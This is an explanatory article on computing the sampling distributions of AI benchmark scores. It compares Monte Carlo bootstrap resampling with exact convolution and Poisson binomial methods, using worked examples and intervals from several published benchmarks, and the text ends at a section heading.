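# Exact Convolution and Monte Carlo Resampling for the Sampling Distribution of AI Benchmark Scores

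## What does a benchmark score estimate, and what changes when it is measured again?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which developers and outside evaluators test an AI model. A grader marks each attempt at an item, in the simplest case as right or wrong, and the benchmark score is the share of attempts that succeed. Public leaderboards rank models by these scores, often reported to a tenth of a percentage point, but testing a model again rarely gives the same score. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. The score also depends on which items the benchmark includes, because another team writing questions of the same kind would have written different ones, some of them harder for the model.

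Evaluators describe this spread with an error bar, which many of them estimate by resampling the recorded results thousands of times. When the score is an average of independent results, they can instead compute its whole distribution directly by convolution, which combines the distributions of independent quantities into the distribution of their sum. With either method, they must first decide what kind of repetition the error bar should describe.

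### The table of results

Suppose a model attempts each of *N* items *k* times. One pass over all the items is a run. The results fill a table with *N* rows and *k* columns, with a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure, and the score is the average of all *N* × *k* entries. The average of a column is the score of one run. The average of a row estimates the item success rate, i.e. the chance that the model solves that item on one attempt. A very small benchmark might look like this:

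| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Run score | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% overall |

### Three targets for one number

An evaluator who reports 50% here might want to predict the model's score on one more run of these four items. That score is random. Suppose the true item success rates equal the shares in the last column. The model then always solves item A and never solves item D. The next run scores 25% if the model fails both B and C, which has probability 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. It scores 75% if the model solves both, also with probability about 0.19, and 50% otherwise. This spread remains however many runs the evaluator has already recorded.

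Scores also vary noticeably between runs in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are) ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

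A different target is the model's expected score on these items, which is the average of the four true item success rates. This is a fixed number, and the average score over repeated runs would converge to it as the number of runs grew. It is the natural target when the items themselves matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving-knowledge test whose questions are published in advance.

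Most leaderboard readers want to know, more broadly, how well the model does at tasks of this kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the items as random draws from an unseen, infinite population of questions. The target is then the expected score on the population, which is the average item success rate over every question that the benchmark might have contained. Miller identifies it with the underlying skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Items A to D are then a sample of four, and the same model would have scored lower on a sample with two items like D. NIST, the US standards agency, in its February 2026 announcement *New Report*, calls the expected score on the given items "benchmark accuracy" and the expected score on the population "generalized accuracy", and advises evaluators to state which one they are estimating.

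The uncertainty in the same 50% is very different for each target. With the success rates assumed above, the score of a single run has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the expected value) of 15 points. The average of four runs, as an estimate of the expected score on these four items, has a standard deviation of about 8 points. For the population, Miller's formula gives 23 points by dividing the standard deviation of the item averages by the square root of *N*.

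People often confuse an interval for an expected score with a forecast of the next result. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, simulated psychology experiments and found that a 95% interval for a true average contains only about 83–84% of the averages from exact repeats of the study. A repeat has its own noise, so the difference between the averages of two equally large studies has twice the variance of either average. The interval contains even fewer new results when the original measurement averages several runs and the forecast is for a single run. If run scores are roughly normally distributed and the evaluator knows their variance, a 95% interval for the expected score on fixed items, built from five runs, will contain the scores of only about 58% of single new runs.

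### Variance between items and variance between attempts

Two quantities govern all of these figures. An attempt on an item with success rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for an item that the model always or never solves and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at *p* = 1/2. Write *w* for the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the population of items, and *b* for the variance of *p* itself from one item to the next. If the items are independent draws, and attempts on an item are independent once its success rate is given, then

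variance of the score = *b*/*N* + *w*/(*Nk*).

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive this split from a two-level model that randomly draws each item's success rate and then the outcome of each of its *k* attempts. Adding items reduces both terms, while increasing *k* reduces only the term that contains *w*. Wang, who measures both components across many benchmarks, calls them data noise and prediction noise. When the target is the expected score on the given items, the items are fixed, so *b*/*N* drops out and only *w*/(*Nk*) remains, with *w* now an average over the benchmark's own items.

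Miller works out a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of *p* is then 1/2 and the average of *p*² is 1/3, so *b* = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and *w* = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The last two columns below give the standard deviation of the score, in percentage points, for a benchmark of 100 items with these values.

| Attempts per item (*k*) | *b* + *w*/*k* | New items, new attempts | Same items, new attempts |
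|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| no limit | 1/12 | 2.9 | 0 |

When a score is used to estimate performance on the whole population of items, attempting every item twice instead of once removes a third of its variance, and four attempts remove half. Even unlimited repetition cannot remove more than two thirds, because the original variance of 1/4 includes 1/12 that comes from the choice of items.

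Repetition can reduce the variance much less on real benchmarks than in Miller's example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each under two prompts. They computed the largest factor by which repetition could reduce the variance, (*b* + *w*)/*b*, which equals 3 in Miller's example. The median across the 14 models with consistent settings was 1.34, enough to narrow an interval by at most 14%. In their table of results, a model on average passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little within-item variation to average away. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and they point out that a benchmark with more items of middling difficulty would benefit more from repetition.

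A common mistake is to pool the 99 × 5 = 495 attempts and treat them as independent trials with one common success rate. This gives a variance of (*b* + *w*)/(*Nk*), which is too small for the population of problems because repeated attempts at one problem don't sample new problems, so *b* should be divided by *N* alone. The pooled variance is also too large for the fixed set of problems, since *b* should not be included there at all. Zhou and colleagues found the pooled interval to be about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the existing ones.

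### Sampling distributions, confidence intervals and coverage

The sampling distribution of a score is the distribution of scores that repeating the measurement would produce, and its standard deviation is the standard error. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes obtaining this distribution by drawing many samples from the population, computing the statistic for each, and collecting the results. For a benchmark, repeating the measurement can mean making new attempts at the same items or drawing new items as well, depending on what the score is meant to estimate.

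A confidence interval is a range that an evaluator computes from the data by a stated rule. When the sampling distribution is close to normal, the usual 95% rule is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% is the rule's coverage, meaning how often the intervals it produces contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage describes a long series of intervals from valid models, not any single interval. An evaluator who publishes a 95% interval from 62% to 72% has therefore not shown that the true value lies inside it with probability 0.95.

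Coverage can also fall short of the stated level. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that serves AI models, bases each main leaderboard entry on three complete runs. It reports an interval of the mean run score plus or minus 1.96*s*/√3, where *s* is the standard deviation of the three scores, to describe variation between runs on the fixed benchmark. Three scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If run scores follow a normal distribution, such an interval covers the expected score about 81% of the time, and reaching 95% would require a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96.

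### The bootstrap and its two errors

An evaluator has one table of results and cannot repeat the evaluation thousands of times. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap, which instead treats the recorded results as though they were the population and draws new samples from them with replacement, so the same result can appear more than once in a sample.

An evaluator can resample a table by question or by run. Question resampling imitates a new benchmark of the same kind. The evaluator draws *N* whole rows, averages them, and repeats, so one resample of the small table might contain item D twice and item A not at all. To imitate new attempts at the same benchmark, the evaluator uses run resampling, which keeps every row and draws *k* entries from each. Item A then always contributes successes, item D always contributes failures, and only B and C vary. Drawing a single entry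 from each row imitates the next single run. The ideal bootstrap distribution is the distribution that infinitely many resamples would give under a stated scheme.

It differs from the true sampling distribution by the plug-in error, which comes from using recorded results in place of the unknown truth. For example, the model failed item D four times, so run resampling sets its success rate on D to zero, but a model that solves D one time in five would fail four attempts in a row with probability 0.41. Question resampling has a related fault in small samples. Hesterberg shows that the bootstrap standard error of an average is too small by a factor of √((*N* − 1)/*N*), which for four items gives 20 points instead of 23.

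Monte Carlo error is the difference between the ideal bootstrap distribution and the estimate that an evaluator gets from a finite number *B* of random resamples. In the small table, the ideal probability that the next run scores 25% is 0.1875, and an estimate from 1,000 resamples typically differs from it by about 0.012. Drawing more resamples reduces this error but not the plug-in error, because resampling adds no information to the table.

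*BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work on business software, reports an interval computed from 10,000 resamples of five run scores. This interval too covers only run-to-run variation on a fixed set of tasks. Drawing five times with replacement from five scores gives only 3,125 possible ordered resamples, or at most 126 if order is ignored. A program could list them all and remove the Monte Carlo error, but the uncertainty from having only five runs would remain.

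Efron noted that the bootstrap distribution can in theory be calculated exactly once the data are known. His simplest example was data made of zeros and ones, where standard binomial formulas give the distribution without random sampling, and he listed direct calculation before Monte Carlo among the available methods. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, since the normal approximation already gives the standard error. Zhang and colleagues found that formula-based and bootstrap intervals were similar on benchmarks of at least 541 items.

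### One benchmark, two published intervals

Evaluators rarely publish task-sampling and run-to-run intervals side by side. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) reports both for a benchmark of 100 software engineering tasks, which seven models attempted five times each. The graders award partial credit, so the entries in the table of results can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the score is still an average. The task-sampling interval uses the standard error of the task averages to estimate how much the score could change with a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. The run-to-run interval uses the standard deviation of the five run scores, divided by √5, to estimate how much it could change with new attempts at the same 100 tasks. Both are 95% intervals, in percentage points.

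| Model | Score | Task-sampling interval | Run-to-run interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | ±3.7 | ±1.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | ±3.5 | ±1.2 |

Whether one model appears better than another can depend on whether the score is meant to estimate performance on the benchmark's own tasks or on tasks of that kind in general. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points. Combining their two run-to-run intervals gives about ±2.4 points for the difference, which suggests a real lead on these particular tasks. For tasks of this kind in general, Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate that the difference is between −1.4 and +9.7 points, so the lead may be due to which tasks the benchmark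 happens to contain. NIST reports similarly that on another benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Both columns have limitations. The ±0.4 for Claude Fable 5.1 may understate its run-to-run variation. Its scores on a single task varied more between attempts than those of any other model, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. If attempts at different tasks vary independently, that implies a run-to-run interval of roughly ±1.5. The published figure is based on the spread of five run scores, which may have fallen close together by chance. The task-sampling interval treats the 100 tasks as a random sample from a defined population, but the benchmark's developers picked them for their difficulty to current models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own programming problems, which they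 chose by date, and say that treating them as a sample from a population is an idealisation.

The choice of target comes before the choice between exact and simulated computation. The target determines which parts of the table the evaluator redraws, and this defines the ideal bootstrap distribution that convolution computes and random resampling approximates. An exact calculation of run-to-run variation for Claude Opus 5.5 would still leave out the variation from the choice of tasks.

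## How does convolution give the exact distribution of a score?

A resampled benchmark score is a sum of random draws divided by a fixed number. Question resampling draws items and run resampling draws attempts, and in both cases the draws are independent. Convolving the distributions of the single draws therefore gives the probability of every possible total.

### The distribution of a sum

Let *X* and *Y* be two independent whole-number quantities, such as the numbers of successes on two groups of items. Their sum can equal *t* in several ways: *X* is 0 and *Y* is *t*, or *X* is 1 and *Y* is *t* − 1, and so on. No two of these cases can happen at once, so their probabilities add up. Because *X* and *Y* are independent, the probability of each case is a product. This gives

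P(*X* + *Y* = *t*) = Σ P(*X* = *s*) × P(*Y* = *t* − *s*),

where the sum runs over every value *s* that *X* can take. The resulting distribution of *X* + *Y* is the convolution of the distributions of *X* and *Y*.

If a model has a success rate of 0.75 on one item and 0.5 on another, it fails both with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and solves both with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. It can solve exactly one in two ways, with a combined probability of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5. To include a third item, the evaluator convolves these three probabilities with the third item's own distribution. The order of the items makes no difference. After each step, the evaluator needs to keep only the probability of each possible total, not which items produced it. For ten items, that means keeping 11 probabilities instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure.

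Convolution requires the item scores to be independent. If a model solves each of two items half the time, convolution gives totals of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. These probabilities are wrong if the model always solves both items or neither, because the total is then never 1. In a bootstrap, the evaluator makes each draw separately, so the draws are independent and convolution gives the ideal bootstrap distribution exactly, even if the recorded results were correlated. Such correlation is still a reason to doubt that the resampling scheme imitates a real repetition of the measurement.

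### Four items, four runs

The following table of results is small enough to work through by hand. The model solved item E in all four runs, F in three, G in two and H in one.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| H | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Run score | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% overall |

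All variances below are for the number of items solved per run, out of four, so they can be compared directly. The standard deviation of the score is a quarter of the standard deviation of this number.

### Question resampling with a single run

Suppose first that the evaluator has only Run 1, with three successes and one failure. Each of four independent draws picks one of the four items at random, so it is a success with probability 0.75. The number of successes in independent trials with the same success rate follows a binomial distribution, written here as Binomial(4, 0.75) for four trials with a success rate of 0.75. It gives totals of 0 to 4 with probabilities of about 0.004, 0.047, 0.211, 0.422 and 0.316.

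The same argument works for any benchmark that grades each item right or wrong. With *N* items and an observed accuracy of *a*, the number of successes in a resample follows Binomial(*N*, *a*), so

P(total = *t*) = C(*N*, *t*) × *a*^*t* × (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *t*),

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* items out of *N*. This is the zero-one case that Efron used as his simplest example. An evaluator who scores 70% on one run of 500 items needs only those two numbers to get the whole ideal bootstrap distribution, which has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.0 percentage points. Ten thousand resamples would approximate the same distribution less accurately.

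This calculation does not depend on which items the model solved. With one attempt per item, the evaluator cannot tell an item that the model always fails from one that it happened to fail this time. The binomial variance therefore combines differences between items with variation between attempts, and the evaluator needs repeated runs to separate the two.

### Run resampling and the Poisson binomial distribution

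With all four runs, the evaluator can keep the items fixed and imitate one new run by drawing one entry from each row. The rows supply success rates of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Items F and G have the rates from the two-item calculation above, so their joint total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375. The next step adds item H:

| Total on F, G and H | Model fails H | Model solves H | Probability |
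|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 × 0.75 | | 0.09375 |
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.125 × 0.25 | 0.40625 |
| 2 | 0.375 × 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.40625 |
| 3 | | 0.375 × 0.25 | 0.09375 |

Item E adds one success to every total, so under run resampling the new run solves 1, 2, 3 or 4 items with probabilities 0.09375, 0.40625, 0.40625 and 0.09375, respectively.

If a model solves each item independently, the number it solves follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials whose success rates may differ. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) traces it to Siméon Denis Poisson, who generalised the binomial model by letting the rates vary. The textbook formula for the probability of *t* successes lists every set of *t* items, calculates the probability that the model solves exactly that set, and adds the results. For 15 successes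 in 30 items there are about 155 million sets, and convolution gives the same answer without listing them.

The calculation can also take the form of ordinary algebra. Each item contributes a factor (1 − *p*) + *pu*, where *p* is its success rate and *u* is a placeholder whose power counts successes. Multiplying the factors for the four items gives

*u*(0.25 + 0.75*u*)(0.5 + 0.5*u*)(0.75 + 0.25*u*) = 0.09375*u* + 0.40625*u*² + 0.40625*u*³ + 0.09375*u*⁴,

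and the coefficient of *u*^*t* is the probability of *t* successes. Multiplying polynomials collects terms in exactly the way that convolution collects cases.

The variances of independent draws add up, so the variance of the total is 0 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.625. An evaluator who ignored the rows, and drew four results at random from all sixteen, would get Binomial(4, 0.625). That distribution has the same average of 2.5 items, but its variance is 4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.9375. Tang and Tang give a formula that accounts for the gap. If *p*ᵢ is the success rate of item *i* and *p̄* is the average of these rates, the Poisson binomial variance is

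*N p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

The first term is the binomial variance. In the example, the rates differ from their average by 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. The squares of these differences add up to 0.3125, which is 0.9375 − 0.625.

A draw from the pooled results can take several entries from the easy item E and none from the hard item H, or the reverse, and this random variation in the mix of items adds to the variance. Run resampling takes exactly one attempt from every item, so the mix never changes. Survey statisticians do the same when they sample a fixed number of people from each community rather than from the whole population at once.

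The difference affects the tails as well as the variance. Tang and Tang report a theorem of Wassily Hoeffding that, among all Poisson binomial distributions with a given average, the ordinary binomial is the most spread out. In the example, the model solves at most one item with probability 0.094 under run resampling and 0.152 under the binomial, and it solves all four with probability 0.094 under run resampling and 0.153 under the binomial. In the extreme case, a model that always solves some items and always fails the rest has no run-to-run variation, but the binomial would give it the same spread as any other model with the same accuracy.

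### Averages over several runs, and two published uses

To simulate the average of *k* new runs, the evaluator draws *k* entries from each row. The number of successes on an item with a recorded share of *p*ᵢ is then Binomial(*k*, *p*ᵢ), and the total's distribution is the convolution of these *N* binomials. Each binomial count is the sum of *k* single attempts, so the total again has a Poisson binomial distribution, with each *p*ᵢ appearing *k* times.

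In four new runs of the example, item E always contributes four successes and each of the other items contributes between zero and four, so the total lies between 4 and 16 successes out of 16. The exact calculation gives a 0.249 probability that the average score is again 62.5%, and a 0.891 probability that it falls between 50% and 75% inclusive. A single new run falls in that range with probability 0.8125. Averaging over four runs reduces the variance from 0.625 to 0.15625.

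Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, used run resampling to calculate confidence intervals for the scores of agents that attempt hacking challenges. Their table has a row for each task and a column for each rollout (a complete attempt by the agent), with twelve rollouts per task by default. They made 5,000 resamples, each time keeping all the tasks, drawing twelve rollouts with replacement within each task, and recalculating the score. They recognised that results vary between tasks as well as between rollouts, but resampled only the rollouts because all their experiments used the same tasks. Their intervals therefore describe repeated attempts at those tasks and don't show how the agents would do on other hacking challenges.

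The score is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the score is the average success rate over tasks, and its ideal bootstrap distribution is a convolution of binomials with twelve trials each. One of the test sets has 36 tasks, so there are 432 rollouts and 433 possible totals of successes. A short program could compute the probability of each total, making the 5,000 resamples unnecessary. With more than one attempt, the tasks still contribute independently, but each task's possible contributions are no longer evenly spaced.

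Treating a score as binomial rather than Poisson binomial can make its interval much wider. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (2026) tests seven models on questions about carbon in Australian soil, including 120 calculation items with 20 responses each. Each of its 10,000 resamples keeps every item and redraws the 20 responses within it. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 84.0%, with a 95% interval from 83.2% to 84.7%. If its 2,400 responses were independent trials with one common success rate, the interval would be roughly twice as wide, at about 1.5 points on either side. The published interval is narrower because the model's success rate varies greatly between calculations, and this variation doesn't widen the interval when the items stay fixed.

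The study also corrects for the shortfall in bootstrap variance that Hesterberg describes. With 20 attempts at each item, it multiplies each resampled deviation from the observed score by √(20/19), or about 1.03. An evaluator can make the same correction without simulation by multiplying each possible score's deviation from the observed score by that factor and leaving its probability unchanged. For the four runs in the example, the factor would be √(4/3), or about 1.15.

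### The same recursion in educational testing

Researchers in educational testing computed the distribution of number-correct scores this way long before language models existed to be tested. In item response theory, a family of statistical models for tests, the chance that a person answers an item correctly depends on the person's ability and on properties of the item, such as its difficulty. In the basic models, a person's answers to different items are independent given their ability, so the number of correct answers for a person of known ability has a Poisson binomial distribution.

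The standard method for computing it takes its name from Lord and Wingersky (1984), in *Comparison of IRT true-score and equipercentile observed-score "equatings"*, who compared two ways of equating tests, i.e. of matching scores on one test to scores on another. Huang and Cai (2021), in *Lord–Wingersky Algorithm Version 2.5 with Applications*, describe how the method starts with the two probabilities for the first item and adds the remaining items one at a time. Write *P*ᵢ(*x*) for the probability of *x* correct answers after *i* items, and *T*ᵢ for the chance of a correct answer to item *i*. Then

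*P*ᵢ(*x*) = *P*ᵢ₋₁(*x*) × (1 − *T*ᵢ) + *P*ᵢ₋₁(*x* − 1) × *T*ᵢ.

A person who has *x* correct answers after item *i* either had *x* before and missed the item, or had *x* − 1 and got it right. Adding item H to items F and G in the example was one step of this recursion. In an illustration by Huang and Cai, a person of average ability has a probability of 0.269 of answering the first item correctly and about 0.354 of answering the second correctly. The recursion gives probabilities of 0.472, 0.433 and 0.095 for zero, one and two correct answers.

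Later researchers extended the recursion to items with more than two possible grades and to weighted items whose scores need not be whole numbers. A version by Cai first computes the distribution of the total score for each group of related items. It then combines the groups, which are independent of each other once the main ability is known.

Psychometricians and benchmark evaluators use the same convolution step but obtain the success rates differently. Psychometricians usually estimate the properties of test items from many people's answers, then calculate the rates for any given ability. An evaluator who uses run resampling estimates each rate from a few attempts by one model. With four runs, the evaluator can record only the rates 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whatever the true rate is.

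### Question resampling with several runs

An evaluator who wants to generalise to new items can redraw whole rows and keep all the recorded attempts on each one. Each draw then contributes that item's average. In the example, the four possible averages are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, each with probability 1/4. All *N* draws come from this distribution, so the distribution of their sum is its *N*-fold convolution with itself.

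Clark and Warr (2021), in *Bootstrapping Through Discrete Convolutional Methods*, apply this idea to bootstrap averages in general. They point out that a recorded sample defines a discrete distribution with equal probability on each observation, so repeated convolution gives the bootstrap distribution of the average. Listing every possible resample soon becomes impossible, because a sample of *n* observations has *n*^*n* ordered resamples, which is 256 when *n* = 4 and 10²⁰⁰ when *n* = 100.

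If the evaluator counts in quarters of an item, the four averages become 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the resampled total has the same distribution as the sum of four fair four-sided dice. Of the 256 equally likely outcomes, 44 give a total of 10, so the resampled score is again 62.5% with probability 0.172. One outcome, in which all four draws pick item H, gives the minimum score of 25%, and one gives 100%. The variance of the total, measured in whole items, is 0.3125. This equals the gap between the binomial and Poisson binomial variances, because both equal the sum of squared differences between the item averages and their overall mean.

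Clark and Warr's method is exact when the possible values lie on an evenly spaced grid, as in their example of 1, 4, 6 and 8. When they replace the 4 with π, no such grid fits, so they round all the values to a grid, once down and once up, which gives upper and lower bounds on the exact distribution. Benchmarks that grade attempts as right or wrong don't need the rounding because, with *k* runs, every item average is a multiple of 1/*k*.

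Several recent benchmarks use this form of resampling. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose bugs in distributed systems, averages three attempts at each bug and redraws the bugs 10,000 times. Its documentation gives the random seed so that others can reproduce the intervals. For a measure that is either 0 or 1 on each attempt, a bug's average can take only four values. The number of bugs at each value would determine the whole ideal bootstrap distribution, so computing it exactly would not require a seed. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle long-term memories, also redraws whole prompt entries, because a model's responses to the same entry are not independent.

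*DistDebug-Bench* describes its intervals as showing sensitivity to the choice of bugs and reports the variation between attempts at the same bug separately, but the intervals also include some of that variation. Three attempts give only an imprecise estimate of a bug's success rate, so some of the spread between the recorded averages is due to chance. Redrawing the averages therefore already includes the noise in the *k* recorded attempts, which is the term *w*/(*Nk*) in the variance of a score on new items.

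### Redrawing items and then attempts

Zhou and colleagues add a second stage for their main intervals on programming problems. After drawing an item, they also draw *k* new results, with replacement, from its *k* recorded attempts. Each draw picks item *i* with probability 1/*N*, and the number of successes is then Binomial(*k*, *p*ᵢ). To account for the random choice of item, the evaluator averages the probabilities of each outcome under the *N* binomials, which gives a mixture distribution for one draw. The evaluator then convolves *N* copies of this mixture, one for each item drawn, to get the distribution of the total number of successes.

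For the example, averaging the four binomials gives:

| Successes in four attempts at a randomly drawn item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.096 | 0.180 | 0.199 | 0.180 | 0.346 |

The high probability of four successes comes mainly from item E. The four-fold convolution of this mixture with itself gives the distribution of the total out of 16. Its variance, again in items per run, is 0.46875, of which 0.3125 comes from redrawing the items and 0.15625 from redrawing four attempts at each. Scores below 25% are now possible because the new attempts at item H can all fail.

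Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage counts part of the attempt noise twice, since the recorded item averages already contain it. In the example this raises the variance by half, because the noise in four attempts at an item is large compared with the differences between items. The noise was relatively small in simulations that Zhou and colleagues based on their own results, so the second stage widened those intervals by only 0.3% to 4.8%. Which interval has better coverage, the narrower or the wider, is a separate question from how to compute it.

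The published figures also show simulation error. The second stage can never reduce the exact variance, but for four of the 16 models the two-stage interval was slightly narrower than the one-stage interval. For Qwen-Turbo, the two-stage interval was 18.6 percentage points wide and the one-stage interval was 19.0. With 2,000 resamples, Monte Carlo error alone can easily produce differences of this size.

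If the evaluator draws only one attempt from each redrawn item, the mixture simplifies to Binomial(4, 0.625) for the number of successes, because a randomly drawn attempt at a randomly drawn item succeeds with probability 0.625. This pooled binomial is the exact bootstrap distribution for one new run on newly drawn items, although it was too wide for a new run on the same four items. Its variance of 0.9375 is the sum of 0.3125 from the items and 0.625 from the attempts.

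The exact calculation gives a probability for every score, so the evaluator can also compare the schemes on quantities that can't be worked out from the variance alone. The last column below gives one of these, the probability that the new score is between 50% and 75% inclusive.

| What the evaluator redraws | Exact distribution of the total | Variance | Standard deviation of the score | Probability of 50–75% |
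|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each original item | Poisson binomial | 0.625 | 19.8 points | 0.813 |
| Four attempts at each original item | Convolution of four different binomials | 0.15625 | 9.9 points | 0.891 |
| Items, with their recorded averages | Four-fold convolution of the item averages | 0.3125 | 14.0 points | 0.727 |
| Items, then four attempts at each | Four-fold convolution of a mixture of binomials | 0.46875 | 17.1 points | 0.626 |
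| Items, then one attempt at each | Binomial(4, 0.625) | 0.9375 | 24.2 points | 0.696 |

When the evaluator redraws items, taking four attempts at each instead of one halves the variance, but it also makes a score from 50% to 75% less likely. This is because one attempt per item allows only five scores, and two of them are 50% and 75%. Four attempts allow 17 scores, some of which, such as 43.75% and 81.25%, fall just outside the range. Normal curves with the same means and variances, used without correcting for the gaps between possible scores, would give the range a probability of 0.53 with four attempts and 0.39 with one, wrongly making it more likely with four. On a benchmark with hundreds of items, the gaps are small and the effect nearly disappears.

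## How is the convolution computed, and when does it become too expensive?

Convolving four items by hand takes a few lines of arithmetic. A short program can convolve several hundred in a fraction of a second, as long as the number of possible total scores stays manageable. That number depends on how many items the benchmark has and how finely the graders score each one.

### Adding one item at a time

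For run resampling with right-or-wrong items, the simplest program applies the Lord–Wingersky recursion to a single array *a*. The entry *a*[*t*] is the probability of exactly *t* successes among the items added so far.

1. Set *a*[0] to 1 and every other entry to 0, because zero items certainly give zero successes.
2. Take the next item, with success rate *p*. For each *t* from the highest total now possible down to 1, replace *a*[*t*] with *a*[*t*] × (1 − *p*) + *a*[*t* − 1] × *p*. Then replace *a*[0] with *a*[0] × (1 − *p*).
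3. Repeat step 2 until all the items are in.

The program works downwards because the update for *t* needs the old value of *a*[*t* − 1]. If it worked upwards, it would use the new value and count the same item more than once.

After *i* items there are *i* + 1 possible totals, so adding item *i* takes *i* + 1 updates. The whole calculation takes *N*(*N* + 3)/2 updates, or roughly *N*²/2, which is about 125,000 for 500 items. Each update takes at most two multiplications and one addition, so an ordinary laptop can finish in about a millisecond. A Monte Carlo bootstrap with 10,000 resamples of the same benchmark makes five million random draws. *Efficient computation for the Poisson binomial distribution* credits Thomas and Taub (1982) with a method that needs about *N*² calculations, compared with about 2^*N* for building the distribution from every pattern of success and failure.

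Many items don't need these updates. If the model failed every recorded attempt at an item, the item never changes the total, and if it solved every attempt, the item only shifts the whole array by one place. In the programming results of Zhou and colleagues, about 80% of problems fell into one of these two groups. A 500-item benchmark with the same pattern would leave 100 items to add, which takes about 5,000 updates. With four runs, the remaining items have only three possible recorded shares, so the evaluator can add all the items with the same share as one binomial and convolve only three binomials, however many items there are.

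### Listing every resample

With very few items, an evaluator can list every possible resample instead. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on seven families of space mission planning tasks, with five test cases in each family. For each agent and family, it computes the average score for all 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered ways of drawing five cases with replacement. It reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages as a 95% interval, which has no Monte Carlo error.

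One of their intervals is easy to check. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 12.25 out of 100 on designing relay networks, with an interval from 0 to 36.75. These figures are consistent with a score of 61.25 on one case and zero on the other four. The number of times a resample includes the successful case is then Binomial(5, 0.2). Its 97.5th percentile is 3, so the upper limit is 3 × 12.25 = 36.75.

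Wang and colleagues hold each recorded run fixed, so their intervals don't cover variation between repeated runs. Three of the intervals are [0, 0] because the agent scored zero on all five cases. Wang and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that the agent would score zero on unseen cases.

The 3,125 resamples reduce to 126 if order is ignored, as with the five run scores in *BC-Bench*. For *N* items, the number of unordered resamples is C(2*N* − 1, *N*), which is 92,378 for ten items and about 69 billion for twenty. For all 35 test cases in AstroAgentBench, it is about 5.6 × 10¹⁹. Convolution avoids this growth by merging resamples that have the same total. If scores range from 0 to 100 and are recorded to two decimal places, 35 of them can have at most 350,001 different totals.

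### The fast Fourier transform

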